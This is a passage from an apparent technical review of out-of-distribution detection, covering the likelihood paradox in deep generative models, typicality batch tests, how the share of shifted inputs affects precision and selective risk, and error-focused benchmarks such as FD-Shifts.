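A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues argued in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that a model's typical set, where nearly all its draws land, can lie away from the region of highest density. In the Gaussian example, clean inputs have a length of about √3,072, or 55.4, and almost never differ from that by more than 3. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that draws practically never land there. The same may be true of Glow, which never generated anything like a house number after training on CIFAR-10.

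In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. As a per-input detector of SVHN, it had an AUROC of 0.02, even lower than the 0.16 of a PixelCNN model, so the inversion doesn't require a deep network. When they flagged inputs whose scores were far from the clean median in either direction, the AUROC rose to 0.76 for the Gaussian and 0.69 for the PixelCNN. But on CelebA, a dataset of faces, this two-sided rule lowered the PixelCNN's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77.

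Li and colleagues object that whether a point is typical depends on the property measured. The centre of the Gaussian has an extremely atypical length, but the average of its 3,072 values is zero, which is typical.

Another explanation is that the score mostly measures how complicated an image's fine detail is. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, compared a full PixelCNN with a restricted one that predicts each pixel only from neighbours up to three pixels away. On CIFAR-10, the clean data, the full model needed 3.12 bits per dimension and the local one 3.25. On SVHN, both needed 2.13. Modelling large-scale structure therefore saves 0.13 bits on CIFAR-10 and nothing on SVHN, while the gap between the datasets is about one bit. FLIF, an ordinary image compression format, produces the same ordering without training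 on either dataset, at 4.19 bits for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN. This is the strongest evidence that simplicity causes much of the inversion on this pair.

The evidence for architecture as a cause is more mixed. A flow usually has to map data with several clusters onto a p_z with a single peak, which can leave regions of high density between the clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained Glow on trousers and sneakers. Giving p_z two peaks instead of one raised the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680, so the digits looked much less normal. But single-peak models trained on trousers alone or sneakers alone still rated shifted inputs as more normal than clean ones, although one kind of clothing should not need a second peak.

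Estimation error is another possible cause. If house numbers can never occur in the clean distribution, a perfect model should give them zero density, and KL(q‖p) would be infinite. Real models give finite scores, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that this suggests poor fit plays some part.

A model that fit the data better might still rate outliers as more normal than clean images. Wang and colleagues trained two models on 80,000 images from a VAE whose density they could approximate, and made outliers by setting half of the VAE's random code to zero. The outliers had a higher density under the VAE than clean images did. A PixelCNN model reproduced this ranking. An energy-based model, a type that sometimes ranks SVHN correctly, gave outliers and clean images much more similar scores than it should have. A model can therefore look like a better detector because its density estimates are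 wrong.

Density also depends on the coordinates used to store the data, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose the brightness b of the car park's pictures is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every brightness has a density of 1. If the engineer stores u = b² instead, the density becomes 1/(2b), which is 5 for a dark picture with b = 0.1 and about 0.56 for a bright one with b = 0.9. The dark picture now has nine times the density of the bright one, so it is rated as more normal, though the pictures haven't changed. This is a mathematical fact rather than a theory about SVHN, and it means a ranking by density can be interpreted only relative to how the data are stored.

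### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the typical-set argument into a batch test. For a batch of n inputs, the statistic is

| −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i) − H(p) |

so an average score that is too high counts against the batch just as much as one that is too low. They estimated H(p) by averaging −log p over the training images. To set the threshold, they drew many batches from held-out clean images and chose a value that about 1% of them exceeded.

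The table shows detection rates for three batch sizes. Every shifted batch came entirely from the other dataset, so δ was 1. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data | Shifted images | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
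| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ten images are often enough to detect a complete change of dataset. Most shifts in *Failing Loudly* required far more images, but most were also much smaller shifts. A KS test on the same scores raised no alarms on batches of two, because even the largest possible distance is below the test's critical value at that size. With the ImageNet model, the KS test detected 89% of batches of 25 CIFAR-10 images, more than the typicality test did.

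We can't expect larger batches to fix the failure in the last row of the table. PixelCNN's scores for NotMNIST and Fashion-MNIST had almost the same distribution. The same thing happened when Glow, trained on CelebA, scored CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In that case, the average score of the shifted images was even closer to the estimated entropy than that of clean test images. With CIFAR-10 as the clean data and CIFAR-100 as the shifted data, the test detected only about 20% of batches of 150.

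### What mixing does to the test

Clean inputs dilute a change in the average score, as they do in other batch tests. Nalisnick and colleagues' main experiments used unmixed batches, but the size of this effect can be roughly estimated from their results. If the scores are approximately normal, detecting 42% of SVHN pairs implies that the mean SVHN score is about 1.7 standard deviations above the clean mean, measured in standard deviations of the clean scores. If only 10% of the inputs were SVHN images (δ = 0.1), the test would need a batch of about 230 images for an even chance of an alarm, compared with two or three if all were SVHN.

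Mixing can also hide a shift almost completely if some shifted inputs score too high and others too low. In a constructed example with the Gaussian model, a batch of 1,000 contains 800 clean inputs, 100 with variance 0.25 and 100 with variance 1.75, so δ = 0.2. On average, the first shifted group scores 1,152 nats above the clean mean and the second scores 1,152 nats below it. These differences cancel, so the expected average for the batch is −4,359 nats, exactly the same as for a clean batch. The typicality test raises an alarm on about 1.5% of such batches, only slightly more than its false-alarm rate of 1%.

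A KS test on the scores detects this shift easily. A tenth of the batch scores below practically every clean input, so the KS distance is about 0.1, roughly twice the critical value at the 1% level. A two-sided per-input detector with thresholds three standard deviations from the clean mean flags all 200 shifted inputs and about two clean ones. The usual one-sided detector flags the 100 shifted inputs with variance 1.75 and accepts the other 100 as unusually normal.

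The cancellation in this example is fragile because it requires equal numbers of both kinds of input. If the engineer draws each input at random from the mixture, the two counts typically differ by about ten, and each extra input moves the average by more than a nat. The threshold is only about 3.2 nats from the clean mean, so the typicality test would flag about 84% of batches. This rate depends on the exceptionally large gaps in the example. If the two groups were only 1.7 standard deviations above and below the clean mean, a distance like the one estimated for SVHN, chance differences in the counts would matter much less and the test would flag only about 4% of batches.

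Comparing several likelihoods at once makes cancellation less likely. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) do this in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using a probabilistic circuit, a model built from many small distributions over different groups of variables. Their batch test compares the average likelihood at many points in the circuit with the exact values for clean data. It did better than typicality and other existing tests on tables and MNIST images. They note that it can't distinguish two distributions whose averages agree at every point, so it would miss a mixture only if the differences cancelled at all of them.

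### Correcting for simplicity

A likelihood ratio subtracts the score of a second, more general model g, giving log p(x) − log g(x). Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why this can help. Applying the entropy identity to both models gives

E_q[log p − log g] = KL(q‖g) − KL(q‖p)

and the entropy of the test inputs disappears. The result still depends on how well g fits those inputs. In the Gaussian example, let g be a normal distribution with variance 4. It fits the inputs with variance 0.25 very badly, so their average ratio is 1,841, compared with 977 for clean inputs, and the ranking is still backwards.

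An image compressor can do better because it adapts to each image. If g could match the variance of any input, KL(q‖g) would be close to zero for every group. The average ratio would then be about 0 for clean inputs, −977 for those with variance 0.25 and −292 for those with variance 1.75, which correctly ranks clean inputs as the most normal. Complexity corrections apply this idea by using the size of the compressed image in place of −log g(x).

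Zhang and colleagues used their local PixelCNN as g, so the ratio measures what the full model captures beyond fine detail. They compared the ratio with complexity corrections in per-input tests, using CIFAR-10 as the clean data. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN likelihood | 0.113 | 0.602 |
| PixelCNN corrected with FLIF | 0.929 | 0.535 |
| Glow corrected with FLIF | 0.950 | 0.736 |
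| Full PixelCNN against local PixelCNN | 0.969 | 0.949 |

The FLIF correction made PixelCNN worse at detecting CelebA. FLIF needs 4.44 bits per dimension for these faces, more than for CIFAR-10, so the correction raises their scores when it should lower them. Wang and colleagues found similar failures with other datasets. For example, a complexity-corrected model trained on TinyImageNet detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 0.39.

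They also question what success on such pairs shows. Their own per-input test checks whether the errors in a model's pixel predictions are correlated. It detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.95 even with a plain Gaussian model, so separating these datasets doesn't require knowledge of objects. They also tested on CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to those in CIFAR-10, with images from the same original collection. There, a PixelCNN model had an AUROC of 0.49 with its plain likelihood and 0.61 with the complexity correction. Their test reached 0.58 with that model and 0.84 with a VAE, so at least some of the necessary information is available.

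A more recent method, from Kim (2026), *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changes the inputs instead of the score. It compares each input with a stored set of clean images and disturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them. This raises the entropy of shifted inputs and restores the expected ranking. The method also works when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that the detection comes mostly from the comparison with stored images rather than from the flow.

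### Better models, worse detectors

A better generative model isn't necessarily better at detecting shifted inputs. Li and colleagues show this with a simple example in which each input is a single number. Clean inputs have mean 0, shifted ones have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A model with its mean at 0 describes the clean data exactly and detects shifted inputs with an AUROC of about 0.855. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it describe the clean data very poorly, but raises its AUROC to about 0.921, because inputs farther to the right now always get a lower likelihood. This improvement depends on the shift being to the right. For shifted inputs with mean −2, the same model's AUROC would be about 0.079.

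They found the same conflict in trained networks. They modeled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian cluster per class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one. The model fitted clean features less and less well, but it detected new classes better at every step. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved as the likelihood of clean images rose, but only up to a point, after which it got worse.

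Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. Li and colleagues scored each image by the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. The score worked fairly well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. The model could often denoise texture images accurately, although it had never trained on them.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this can happen even with an ideal denoiser. They split the difference in average reconstruction error between shifted and clean inputs into two parts:

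difference = (how much harder shifted inputs are to denoise) + (mismatch between the distributions)

The mismatch is never negative, but the first part is negative if shifted inputs are easier to denoise, and it can outweigh the mismatch. In the Gaussian example, the noisy input is αx + βε, where ε is standard normal noise and α² + β² = 1. The ideal denoiser's expected squared error is

β⁴‖x‖² + 3,072 α²β²

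It depends on x only through its length, so reconstruction error ranks the inputs in exactly the same order as the likelihood did.

Newer per-input scores therefore use more than the size of the error. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines the slope and curvature of the diffusion model's log-density into one number and flags values that are rare among clean inputs, whether high or low. *EigenScore* (2025) measures how uncertain the denoiser is about the original image. DUO combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features to small changes in the input. Javid and colleagues report that DUO's average AUROC across 12 pairs of datasets is about six percentage points higher than that of EigenScore, the strongest earlier method, with less than a thirtieth of the computing time. DUO needs no shifted inputs for calibration, but it chooses an internal layer by testing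 how well each one separates clean images from rotated or flipped copies, so the chosen layer may suit some real shifts better than others.

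## How does the share of shifted inputs change which detector looks best?

Most comparisons of per-input detectors use AUROC or FPR95. Neither depends on δ, the share of shifted inputs, because both compare the scores of the clean and shifted groups regardless of their sizes. Doubling the number of foggy photographs in a test set, for example, would leave both figures the same, apart from chance. (A batch test's detection rate does rise with δ.) But the number of mistakes a per-input detector makes in a day depends on δ, and the choice of the best detector can too.

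### Base rates and precision

Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that really are shifted. If a detector flags a fraction a of clean inputs and a fraction t of shifted ones, then

precision = δt / [δt + (1 − δ)a]

Take a detector that flags 5% of clean inputs and 57% of shifted ones, so its FPR95 is 0.43. Suppose the shifted inputs are new classes, such as tractors, which the classifier always gets wrong. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels 4% of the clean inputs that the detector accepts. For 1,000 inputs, the expected results are:

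| δ | Shifted, flagged | Shifted, missed | Clean, flagged | Precision | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 285 | 215 | 25 | 92% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 57 | 43 | 45 | 56% | 8.6% |
| 0.01 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 49.5 | 10% | 4.4% |

With the same detector, almost every flag is correct when half the inputs are shifted (δ = 0.5), but nine flags in ten are false alarms when only 1% are shifted (δ = 0.01).

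*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, also notes that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), unlike AUROC, depends on the share of shifted inputs. A detector that guesses has a precision equal to the share δ at every threshold, so an AUPR of 0.5 is no better than guessing at δ = 0.5 but very good at δ = 0.01. In the medical image tests of *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), shifted images often greatly outnumber clean ones, which raises AUPR when shifted images count as positives and lowers it when clean images do. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) deals with this by reporting average precision separately for each share.

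An engineer can measure a and t once, on a test set with plenty of both clean and shifted inputs, then calculate the precision at any δ. A test set of 1,000 inputs with a realistic δ of 0.01 would include only about ten shifted ones, too few to measure t well. The calculation assumes that the shifted inputs in deployment resemble those in the test set.

The detector that makes the fewest mistakes can also change with δ. A stricter detector than the one above might flag only 0.5% of clean inputs and 20% of shifted ones. At δ = 0.5, the original detector makes 240 mistakes per thousand inputs, counting both false alarms and missed shifts, while the stricter one makes about 400. At δ = 0.01, the original makes 54 and the stricter one makes 13. They make equally many near δ = 0.11. But at δ = 0.01, a detector that never flagged anything would make only ten mistakes, fewer than either. At such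 a low share, a detector is worth having only if a missed shift is worse than a false alarm, or if its flags have some other use.

### Clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong

Another use of a detector is to catch the classifier's ordinary mistakes. In the last row of the table, about 42 wrong labels get past the detector, 38 of them on clean inputs. This may be typical, since Zhu and colleagues note that most inputs to a deployed system come from familiar classes.

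*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) defines a task in which a system accepts or rejects each input from the mixture q. All the shifted inputs belong to new classes. An accepted input has a loss of 0 if it is clean and correctly classified, β if it is clean and misclassified, and 1 − β if it is shifted. The operator chooses β, between 0 and 1, according to which of the two errors is worse.

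Let e be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs, and let A_c, A_w and A_s be the fractions that the system accepts of correctly labelled clean inputs, wrongly labelled clean inputs and shifted inputs. The selective risk is then

R = [β(1 − δ)e·A_w + (1 − β)δ·A_s] / [(1 − δ)(1 − e)A_c + (1 − δ)e·A_w + δ·A_s]

If the classifier labels a clean example of a van as a car, flagging that example counts as a false alarm in an ordinary test of shift detection but lowers the risk under this formula. The system should therefore separate correct predictions on clean inputs from everything else.

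A score can improve at ordinary shift detection while getting worse at this task. In an example from Xia and Bouganis, energy separated iNaturalist images from clean ones better than MSP did. Most of its advantage came from scoring misclassified clean images as more normal, and it was no better than MSP at separating iNaturalist images from correctly classified clean ones.

### Where the ranking reverses

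Xia and Bouganis trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them with nine datasets of shifted images, whose classes were not in the training data. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated correct from wrong predictions on clean images with an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.821 for energy. Energy was slightly better at separating shifted images from correctly classified clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.921 compared with 0.910 for MSP.

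The network misclassified 19% of clean images. In a mixture where a fraction δ of the images are shifted, the system should reject the shifted images and the misclassified clean images, which make up a fraction 0.19(1 − δ) of the mixture. As Xia and Bouganis point out, the AUROC for the whole task is a weighted average of the separate AUROCs for these two groups. Unlike the ordinary AUROC, it depends on δ, because δ changes the proportions of the two groups.

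| δ | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.821 |
| 0.1 | 0.906 | 0.857 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.905 |
| 0.6 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.919 |

The two scores are equal when 0.19 × 0.0836 × (1 − δ) = 0.0106 × δ, which gives δ = 0.6. MSP is better unless more than about 60% of the inputs are shifted, even though energy is better at detecting shifted images.

With a fixed threshold, the ranking of the two detectors reverses at a different share of shifted inputs. When each detector's threshold is set to accept 95% of correct clean predictions, MSP also accepts 52% of wrong clean predictions and 43% of shifted images, while energy accepts 70% of the wrong predictions and 35% of the shifted images. If both kinds of error are weighted equally (β = 0.5), energy has the lower risk once the share of shifted inputs, δ, exceeds about 0.30. For another network, DenseNet-121, the same calculation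 gives 0.62.

Which detector looks best also depends on the kind of shift. Four of the datasets look very different from ImageNet-200: textures, random noise, frames from colonoscopies and microscope images of colorectal cancer. If the shifted inputs came only from these four, in equal numbers, energy's AUROC would overtake MSP's near δ = 0.31. On the four datasets that Xia and Bouganis class as closer to ImageNet-200, energy's average AUROC is lower than MSP's, so energy would not overtake MSP at any δ.

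Their own experiments with different shares agree with this. They pooled the shifted datasets, sampled from them to vary δ, and measured selective risk. MSP was best when wrong predictions on clean inputs made up most of the risk, which happens at small δ or large β. Energy did worse than MSP at most or all settings on the pooled data. It clearly beat MSP at large δ on the very different datasets, but never on the closer ones.

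An experiment in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) covers the case where δ = 0. On clean CIFAR-10 images, MSP detected the classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for a simple feature-distance score. A combination of MSP, entropy and distance scored 0.881, so adding the distance made error detection worse. These results come from a single training run on one network.

### A combined score

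Since MSP and other scores are good at different parts of the task, Xia and Bouganis combined them. Their score, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), can be written with MSP as

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(s − a)))

The detector rejects inputs with low values. The second score, s, tends to be lower for shifted inputs. One choice for s measures how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions in which clean features vary, negated so that unusual inputs score low. The constant a is three standard deviations below the clean average of s, and b is one divided by that standard deviation.

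For an input with an average s, the second factor is 1 + e⁻³, or about 1.05, so SIRC ranks it almost exactly as MSP would. If s is five standard deviations below average, the factor is about 8.4, and SIRC treats an image with an MSP of 0.9 almost as if its MSP were 0.16.

The table compares the scores at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct clean predictions. The last two columns show the share of accepted predictions that would be wrong, calculated from Xia and Bouganis's ResNet-50 results.

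| Score | Wrong clean, accepted | Shifted, accepted | Wrong at δ = 0.1 | Wrong at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 43% | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% | 18.3% | 38.7% |
| SIRC | 52% | 35% | 15.2% | 36.8% |

SIRC matches the better of the other two scores in each of the first two columns, so it has the lowest error rate at both shares. In the experiments with varying shares, an entropy-based version of SIRC improved on MSP more consistently than any other method, and did worse than MSP only when wrong predictions on clean data dominated the risk.

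SIRC multiplies the classifier's uncertainty, so it has little effect when that uncertainty is close to zero. The tractor in the three-class example had an MSP of 0.999998. SIRC would score it like an ordinary input with an MSP of 0.9 only if s were about 14 standard deviations below average.

### The best possible rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rejection rule, which adds two terms instead of multiplying them. For a system that must accept a fixed fraction of clean inputs, the rule rejects x if

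β[1 − max_k p(k | x)] + (1 − β) × [δ/(1 − δ)] × [r(x)/p(x)]

is above a threshold. The first term is the chance that the label is wrong if the input is clean. The second depends on how much more common the input is among shifted inputs than among clean ones. Its weight includes the odds δ/(1 − δ), which are 1 at δ = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at δ = 0.01. When shifts are rare, the system should mostly act on the classifier's doubt, but an input that is extremely unlikely to be clean should still be rejected, however confident the classifier is.

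These quantities aren't known exactly, so Narasimhan and colleagues estimate them. Their "black-box" version needs only clean training data. It uses MSP for the first term and an existing detector's score in place of the density ratio. They tested it with CIFAR-100 as the clean data and δ = 0.5, measuring the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the risk over different rejection rates (lower is better). On SVHN house numbers, the black-box rule got 0.204, compared with 0.270 for SIRC and 0.318 for MSP. On textures, using the same detector, it got 0.461, worse than MSP's 0.350. The form of the rule is optimal, but a poor estimate of the density ratio can make it perform worse than a rule that ignores the ratio.

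Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that no algorithm can solve this problem in general from clean data alone. Two situations can have identical clean data but require different rules because their shifted inputs differ, and an algorithm given only the clean data can't tell them apart. The proof covers algorithms that make no assumptions about the distributions. Like Garov and Chaudhuri's result for shift detection, it doesn't rule out methods that do.

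### Estimating the share from unlabelled inputs

A system in use collects unlabelled inputs, which follow the mixture q. Dividing the mixture formula by p(x) gives

q(x)/p(x) = 1 − δ + δ × r(x)/p(x)

For an input that could not be shifted, r(x) is zero and the ratio is 1 − δ. Suppose fog never affects the car park's midday pictures. If these make up 20% of the clean reference pictures but 14% of a new batch, the ratio is 0.7, so δ is about 0.3. This assumes nothing else has changed the share of midday pictures.

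Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a network to tell clean inputs from the unlabelled mixture, then average the ratio over inputs that are certain to be clean. In their experiments, they averaged over randomly chosen clean images, which underestimates δ if some shifted images resemble clean ones.

Franc and colleagues fit δ, the share of shifted inputs in the mixture, as part of the model that separates the clean sample from the mixture. If the two samples are equally large, the probability that an input came from the clean sample is at most 1/(2 − δ), because the mixture contains clean inputs too. This maximum is 0.67 at δ = 0.5 and 0.53 at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.01 it is 0.503, barely above the 0.5 expected with no shifted inputs, so small shares are hard to estimate.

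More data isn't always enough to determine δ, the share of shifted inputs. If half of the foggy pictures looked exactly like ordinary clear ones, a δ of 0.3 would produce the same mixture as a δ of 0.15 with only visibly foggy pictures. Franc and colleagues therefore require that the shifted distribution isn't itself a mixture of the clean distribution and another one.

With ImageNet as the clean data, their method had an average risk of 4.2% to 7.4% on five shifted datasets, compared with 9.4% to 17.5% for MSP. But its unlabelled mixtures contained images from the same shifted datasets as the tests. When Narasimhan and colleagues used the same kind of shifted images in the mixture and the test, their mixture-trained estimator beat the black-box versions on five of seven datasets. When the kinds differed, a black-box version won seven of ten comparisons. Unlabelled data may therefore help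 with the kinds of shift it contains, but not necessarily with others.

Franc and colleagues also chose an objective that leaves out δ:

(1 − w) × (error rate on accepted clean inputs) + w × (fraction of shifted inputs accepted)

subject to accepting at least a set fraction of clean inputs. This is convenient because δ is unknown and can change, but the operator must still choose the weight w. If both kinds of error cost the same and the system accepts 90% of clean inputs, w = 0.5 gives the same priorities as minimising the total number of accepted errors at δ = 0.47. For δ = 0.01, the matching weight would be about 0.01.

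These methods treat every accepted shifted input as an error, which is wrong for covariate shifts such as light fog. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) compare how common inputs like a given one are among correct predictions and among wrong ones, whether or not it is shifted. Their scores did better than existing ones under covariate shift. The share of shifted inputs still matters in principle, because fog adds new kinds of mistakes and they estimate both groups from training images, which include no shifted inputs (δ = 0).

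### The threshold that AUROC leaves out

A detector in use needs a threshold as well as a score. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object that AUROC hides the choice of threshold. A perfect AUROC means only that at least one threshold gives no errors, and a slightly different threshold might give many. Benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each shifted dataset, although a deployed system must use one threshold for all inputs. FPR95 avoids that problem if the threshold is set to accept 95% of clean inputs, but not if it is set to flag 95% of each shifted dataset.

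Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For scores in that range, this simplifies to

AUTC = (1 + mean clean score − mean shifted score) / 2

Lower values of the new measure are better. Like AUROC, the measure doesn't depend on δ. It is 0.37 for the ten car-park photographs in the first example. Taking the square root of every score would raise it to 0.40, even though the engineer could adjust the threshold and make the same decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. Their advice to fix one threshold in advance, without using the final test data, is more useful than the new measure.

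In the most recent work on the task, *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an input only if it passes two thresholds, one on a shift score and one on a confidence score. They measure F1, which combines the fraction of accepted inputs that are clean and correctly labelled with the fraction of all clean inputs that are accepted and correctly labelled. F1 depends on δ because accepted shifted inputs lower the first fraction.

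Each F1 here is the best over all pairs of thresholds. Adding a second threshold can't lower this figure, because it can always be set to accept everything. Even so, the gains from a second score were small. With ImageNet as the clean data, MSP alone reached an F1 of 70.6% on new classes similar to the familiar ones and 79.1% on more distant ones. Adding the best second score raised these to 70.7% and 79.6%.

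The choice of threshold mattered more. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds using CIFAR-100 as clean data and CIFAR-10 as shifted data, then applied them to a test set of CIFAR-100 images and MNIST digits. With two thresholds, F1 was 26.0%, but the best thresholds for that test set would have given 31.9%. MSP alone would have reached 27.2% with its best threshold.

Even when a threshold is chosen with a statistical guarantee, its error rate still depends on δ, the share of shifted inputs. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled clean calibration images to choose an entropy threshold, with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. On clean test images, the system accepted 84.8%, and 2.05% of those predictions were wrong. The guarantee applies only to inputs like the calibration images. If some inputs came from new classes and the system accepted 40% of them, the error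 rate among accepted predictions would exceed 5% once δ passed about 0.06.

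## Should a detector be judged by the shifts it finds or the errors it stops?

An engineer can build a per-input detector to flag shifted inputs or to flag wrong predictions. The ten photographs from the car park show where the two targets differ.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A, B, D, G, H | E |
| Shifted | C | F, I, J |

A perfect shift detector would flag the foggy pictures in the bottom row, and a perfect error detector would flag the wrong labels in the right-hand column. Their results would differ on C, a foggy picture with the correct label, and E, a clear picture with a wrong one. The shift detector would therefore stop three of the four errors and reject one correct label.

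Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should detect errors, and that detecting shifts is a poor stand-in for this. Their evidence, like all the results in this section, concerns per-input detectors.

### Where a shift begins

Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images and tested a ResNet-34 network on them. Its accuracy was 0.937 on the original images and 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Nothing in this sequence marks where the images become shifted. If the experimenter tags the images at factor 2 as shifted, a perfect shift detector rejects them all, although the network classifies four in five correctly. Tagging them as clean would make the detector accept them all, including the fifth that the network misclassifies.

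The error target avoids this choice because each prediction is either right or wrong, though the correct label can be doubtful in extreme cases. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of their most washed-out pictures still shows a dog. They also consider calling a set of images shifted if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That definition is clear, but it applies to a batch rather than a single image, so it suits a batch test for harmful shift better than a per-input detector.

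### What a perfect shift detector misses

To measure how much the two targets differ in practice, Guérin and colleagues combined each of three clean datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine kinds of shifted images. Three of the nine were new classes, three were covariate shifts (brightness, blur and coarse pixels) and three were adversarial attacks. Using two networks gave 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect shift detector by reading the hidden tags, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

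Across the scenarios with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and all the errors it missed were on clean images. Under covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct predictions.

These shares depend on δ. If new classes are the only shift and the network mislabels a fraction e of clean inputs, a perfect shift detector catches

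δ / [δ + (1 − δ)e]

of the errors. With e = 0.063, as for the ResNet-34 above, that is 94% at δ = 0.5 but only 14% at δ = 0.01.

The choice of target also changed which real detector looked best. The detector Outside-the-Box records the range of each internal feature over the training images and flags anything outside it. It caught the largest share of errors of the six detectors compared, but it had no visible advantage when Guérin and colleagues scored the same detectors on finding shifts.

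A detector meant to catch errors may also work slightly better if it is fitted without the training images that the network misclassifies. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the recorded ranges. Leaving them out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised its average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

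### The risk-coverage curve

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, built a large benchmark around errors, called FD-Shifts. Its main measure comes from the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the fraction of inputs that the system accepts, and the curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. For the ten photographs, we accept the most normal one first and then add the others in order of score:

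| Photographs accepted | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among them | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average height of this curve, and lower is better. The simple average of the ten risks is 0.18. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines, which gives 0.16. If the detector had ranked all four errors last, the simple average would be 0.11. The AURC can't reach zero here because at full coverage the system accepts every error the classifier makes.

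AURC therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the detector's ranking. Jaeger and colleagues want this because some detectors change how the classifier trains. ConfidNet, for example, separated right from wrong predictions on clean CIFAR images better than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages a softmax score over many runs with random parts of the network switched off. But the network with dropout made fewer classification errors, and its AURC was lower than ConfidNet's on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it would let fewer silent failures through.

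### What FD-Shifts found

The benchmark trains classifiers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, wildlife photographs (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON-17) and groups of ImageNet classes (BREEDS). The shifts include 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, new classes, and unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes, such as a new breed of ape. The unfamiliar varieties are covariate shifts because the familiar label, such as "ape", is still correct.

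None of the tested methods beat the softmax baselines across this range. Either plain MSP or its dropout average was best or close to best on every clean test set and every covariate shift. Shift-detection methods did better only on some new classes. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for one case, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-100.

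| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 456 | 470 |

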